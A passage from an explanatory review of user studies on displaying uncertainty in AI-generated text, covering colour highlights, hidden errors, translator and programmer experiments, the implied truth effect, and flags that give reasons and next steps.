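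Everyone first saw the plain answer and then six versions of it. These used three designs, each applied once to phrases and once to single terms. The first design coloured all of the text on a scale from red (contradicts the source) to green (agrees with it). The second coloured only the parts that scored below a threshold, and the third added the numerical scores.

In both experiments, people liked the version that coloured every phrase best. It also raised trust in the AI system on a seven-point scale, from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. In the first, people also found the answer's accuracy easier to judge with this version than with plain text. In the second, which used medical and workplace questions, that advantage was not significant, and numbers on single terms made accuracy harder to judge (3.57 compared with 4.81 for plain text). One participant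 complained that the numbers in coloured bubbles made the text hard to read.

The researchers didn't ask participants to find errors, so these ratings don't show that the colours helped anyone find them. The colours were also unusually reliable. The researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they calculated them by comparing the altered answer with a correct version, which doesn't exist for a new briefing.

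### Hiding the weak parts

A tool can also hide doubtful content. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared hiding with highlighting, using ChatGPT's biographies of eight little-known people. The biographies contained 34 claims on average, of which about 15 were wrong. The 148 participants, all employees of the researchers' company, each read four biographies in one of five versions. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia article to check.

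| Version of the biography | Trust in the model (1 to 5) | Right judgments | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct facts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People trusted the model more when its errors were hidden than when they were shown, with or without highlights. People who didn't see the errors also judged statements better than those who saw them highlighted in orange. The orange group judged statements worse than the plain-text group and opened Wikipedia less often, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the drop in Wikipedia use is real, it resembles the effect of the reasoning diagram, since people relied on the flags instead of the source.

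The versions that hid errors had a large advantage because human fact-checkers had labelled every fact, so hiding removed only real errors. A tool that deleted whatever the SpanUQ probe flagged would remove about as many true claims as false ones, and the errors the probe missed would stay in a text that readers trust more.

### Is higher trust a success?

When Do and Geyer removed the errors, the biographies became more accurate, so readers had good reason to trust them more. In the colour experiments, trust in the system rose even though the text was the same and much of it was still wrong. That extra trust may be reasonable if the colours mark the errors correctly, but unreliable colours could look just as helpful, and a trust rating alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

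Do and colleagues report that people who at first thought the answer was inaccurate trusted the system more after they saw the colours, while those who had thought it accurate trusted it less. The researchers see this as a sign that the colours brought trust closer to the right level. But part of the pattern could be a statistical effect, because people who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more average one the next. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the plain answer as accurate.

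Trust and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges raised accuracy but reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that chose its display by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the hedges. The higher trust that Xu and colleagues found with underlined quotations is also hard to interpret. A council choosing a tool should compare how many planted errors its staff find with and without the flags.

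### Professional translators

Most participants in these experiments were judging subjects they knew little about. People who review text for a living might use flags better. Professional translators who correct machine translations are a close comparison, and *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 of them. In the main task, 24 translators corrected Italian or Dutch machine translations of the same 64 English documents, which were social media posts and summaries of medical research.

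The translators worked in four groups, with three people per group in each language:

- One group had no highlights.
- One group had highlights from XCOMET, a model that had learned from errors marked by people.
- One group had highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty.
- One group had highlights made by people. They marked the passages that at least two of three other professional translators had changed.

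The last group shows roughly how much translators could gain from much better software. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. On medical texts, two thirds of the translators given highlights worked more slowly with them than without, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds worked faster with highlights, some up to three times faster. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term can require a long search, while a clumsy phrase in a post is quick to fix.

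Highlights also changed how much people edited, but the direction depended on the language. Translators into Italian edited more with highlights, changing 12 to 16% of the text instead of 5%, while translators into Dutch edited less, changing 9 to 11% instead of 14%. The setup was the same in both languages, so Sarti and colleagues think cultural factors may have played a part. With only three people in each group, the habits of individual translators could also explain some of the gap.

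Editing improved the translations a great deal with or without highlights, and overall quality scores differed little between the groups. Italian translations edited with human-made highlights had fewer errors left, but the difference in Dutch was much smaller. The benefit was clearer for 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a reversed negation or a changed number. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these than translators without. Such errors resemble the false claims that a reviewer of a briefing has to find.

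The translators didn't notice this benefit. Most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and people rated the human-made highlights no more useful than the automatic ones. Some called the highlights a distraction. Others stopped relying on them after seeing them miss errors, and went back to checking every sentence. This was sensible because the flags were incomplete, but it meant the highlights couldn't save them much time.

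### Programmers and the choice of what to highlight

Flags can fail by marking the wrong thing. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues had 30 programmers fix code that Codex, an OpenAI model, had written for three short tasks. Each programmer did one task without highlights and one with each of two kinds of highlight. One kind marked words and symbols that the model had given a low probability. The other marked those that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when fixing the same code. Both kinds covered almost the same amount of text, about 200 characters over the three tasks.

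| Measure | No highlights | Low model probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted pieces left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

People worked faster and made more targeted changes with highlights based on earlier edits than with highlights based on probabilities, which brought no benefit over plain code. Accuracy followed the same order, but with 30 people the differences could easily be due to chance.

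In one of the tasks, the program had to convert a number to base 7, and its only error in the tests was an extra "0" at the end. The edit-based highlights marked just that character, while the probability-based ones marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". A model often gives a correct word a low probability because there are several good ways to continue. In a briefing, "opened" in "opened in 1998" could get a low probability because "began service" would have fit just as well.

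The better highlights relied on other people's earlier fixes to the same code, which a reviewer won't usually have. They also missed problems that those people had missed. With the "0" deleted, the program passed all the tests but still failed in one unusual case they didn't cover. A council could still use the idea by recording which kinds of claims its staff correct. If staff have often had to fix quotations and officials' names, a tool could flag those first, even when the model's confidence in them is high.

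### What readers infer from unmarked text

All of these displays leave some text unmarked, and readers may draw conclusions from that too. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that they did with news headlines. In the first experiment, with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made those headlines less believable, but made the unmarked false headlines more believable than when no headlines had warnings. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern when participants decided which headlines they would share.

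The readers' inference was reasonable. If someone checks every headline and warns about the false ones, a missing warning is good evidence that a headline is true. But readers can't tell whether anyone has checked an unmarked headline. When the researchers also labelled some true headlines "verified", it became clearer that unlabelled ones were unchecked, and the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

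The same reasoning applies to a check list. Suppose a text has 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, and a tool flags 12 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones. Of the 80 claims without a flag, 72 are true, or 90%, so a reader is right to trust them somewhat more than the text as a whole. But a reader who thinks the tool catches 19 of the 20 errors will expect 72 of 73 unflagged claims to be true, or about 99% rather than 90%.

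None of the experiments with model text described above was designed to test this effect. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, who built SpanUQ, warn that readers may treat unhighlighted text as safe, but they didn't measure whether readers do. The closest design is the second experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). One group saw only the low-confidence measurements in a search tool's answers coloured red, another also saw high-confidence measurements in green, and a third saw no colours. Comparing the two coloured groups could show whether readers treat an unmarked figure differently from one marked green. But the experiment tested how colours affect people's decisions, not whether unmarked figures become more believable. Kim and colleagues count it among the studies that support showing uncertainty, particularly when the confidence estimates are well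 calibrated.

The results of Kim and colleagues show no sign that a missing hedge makes a wrong answer more convincing, though the comparison is rough. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who saw general hedges on some other answers were right 33% of the time, and people who saw first-person hedges were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models of a few questions, so they can't rule out a small effect. Hedges may also affect readers differently from colours, because a cautious opening can make the whole system seem less reliable.

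By contrast, coloured words raised agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. This could be because readers took the pale words as confirmed, but the researchers didn't ask them which words they believed. A direct test would plant false claims in a model's text, flag only some of them, and compare belief in the unflagged ones with belief in the same claims in a text without flags.

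Until someone runs that test, a tool can at least list what it has and hasn't checked. If the list reads "Checked: 12 figures and 3 quotations. Not checked: names and dates", the official can see that the missing flag on Verrin's name is not evidence that the name is correct.

### Reasons and next steps

People in several of these studies wanted to know why a tool had flagged something. Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked what a confidence score was based on. Programmers wanted explanations that would help them diagnose the fault, and control over how much the tool highlighted. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants found it hard to act on the scores because they didn't understand where the scores came from. Sarti and colleagues propose adding suggested corrections to highlights, so that a translator can see why a passage might be wrong.

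*U-Lens* (2026) takes up this idea by adding reasons and next steps to the flag. In the Marrowby briefing, "[unsure]" after the tram line's length could become "[unsure: the report gives 14 kilometres in its text and 12.4 in a table; ask the operator which is right]". The official can then see what is in doubt and where to check it. For the commissioner, the flag could be "[from memory, may have changed: see the council's current staff page]".

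The reason and the next step could affect checking differently. People given the reasoning diagram, which explained a lot, opened fewer links. A reason that sounds complete might also reduce checking, especially if the model made it up. A next step sends the official to a source outside the model, where they can find even a confident error such as Verrin's name.
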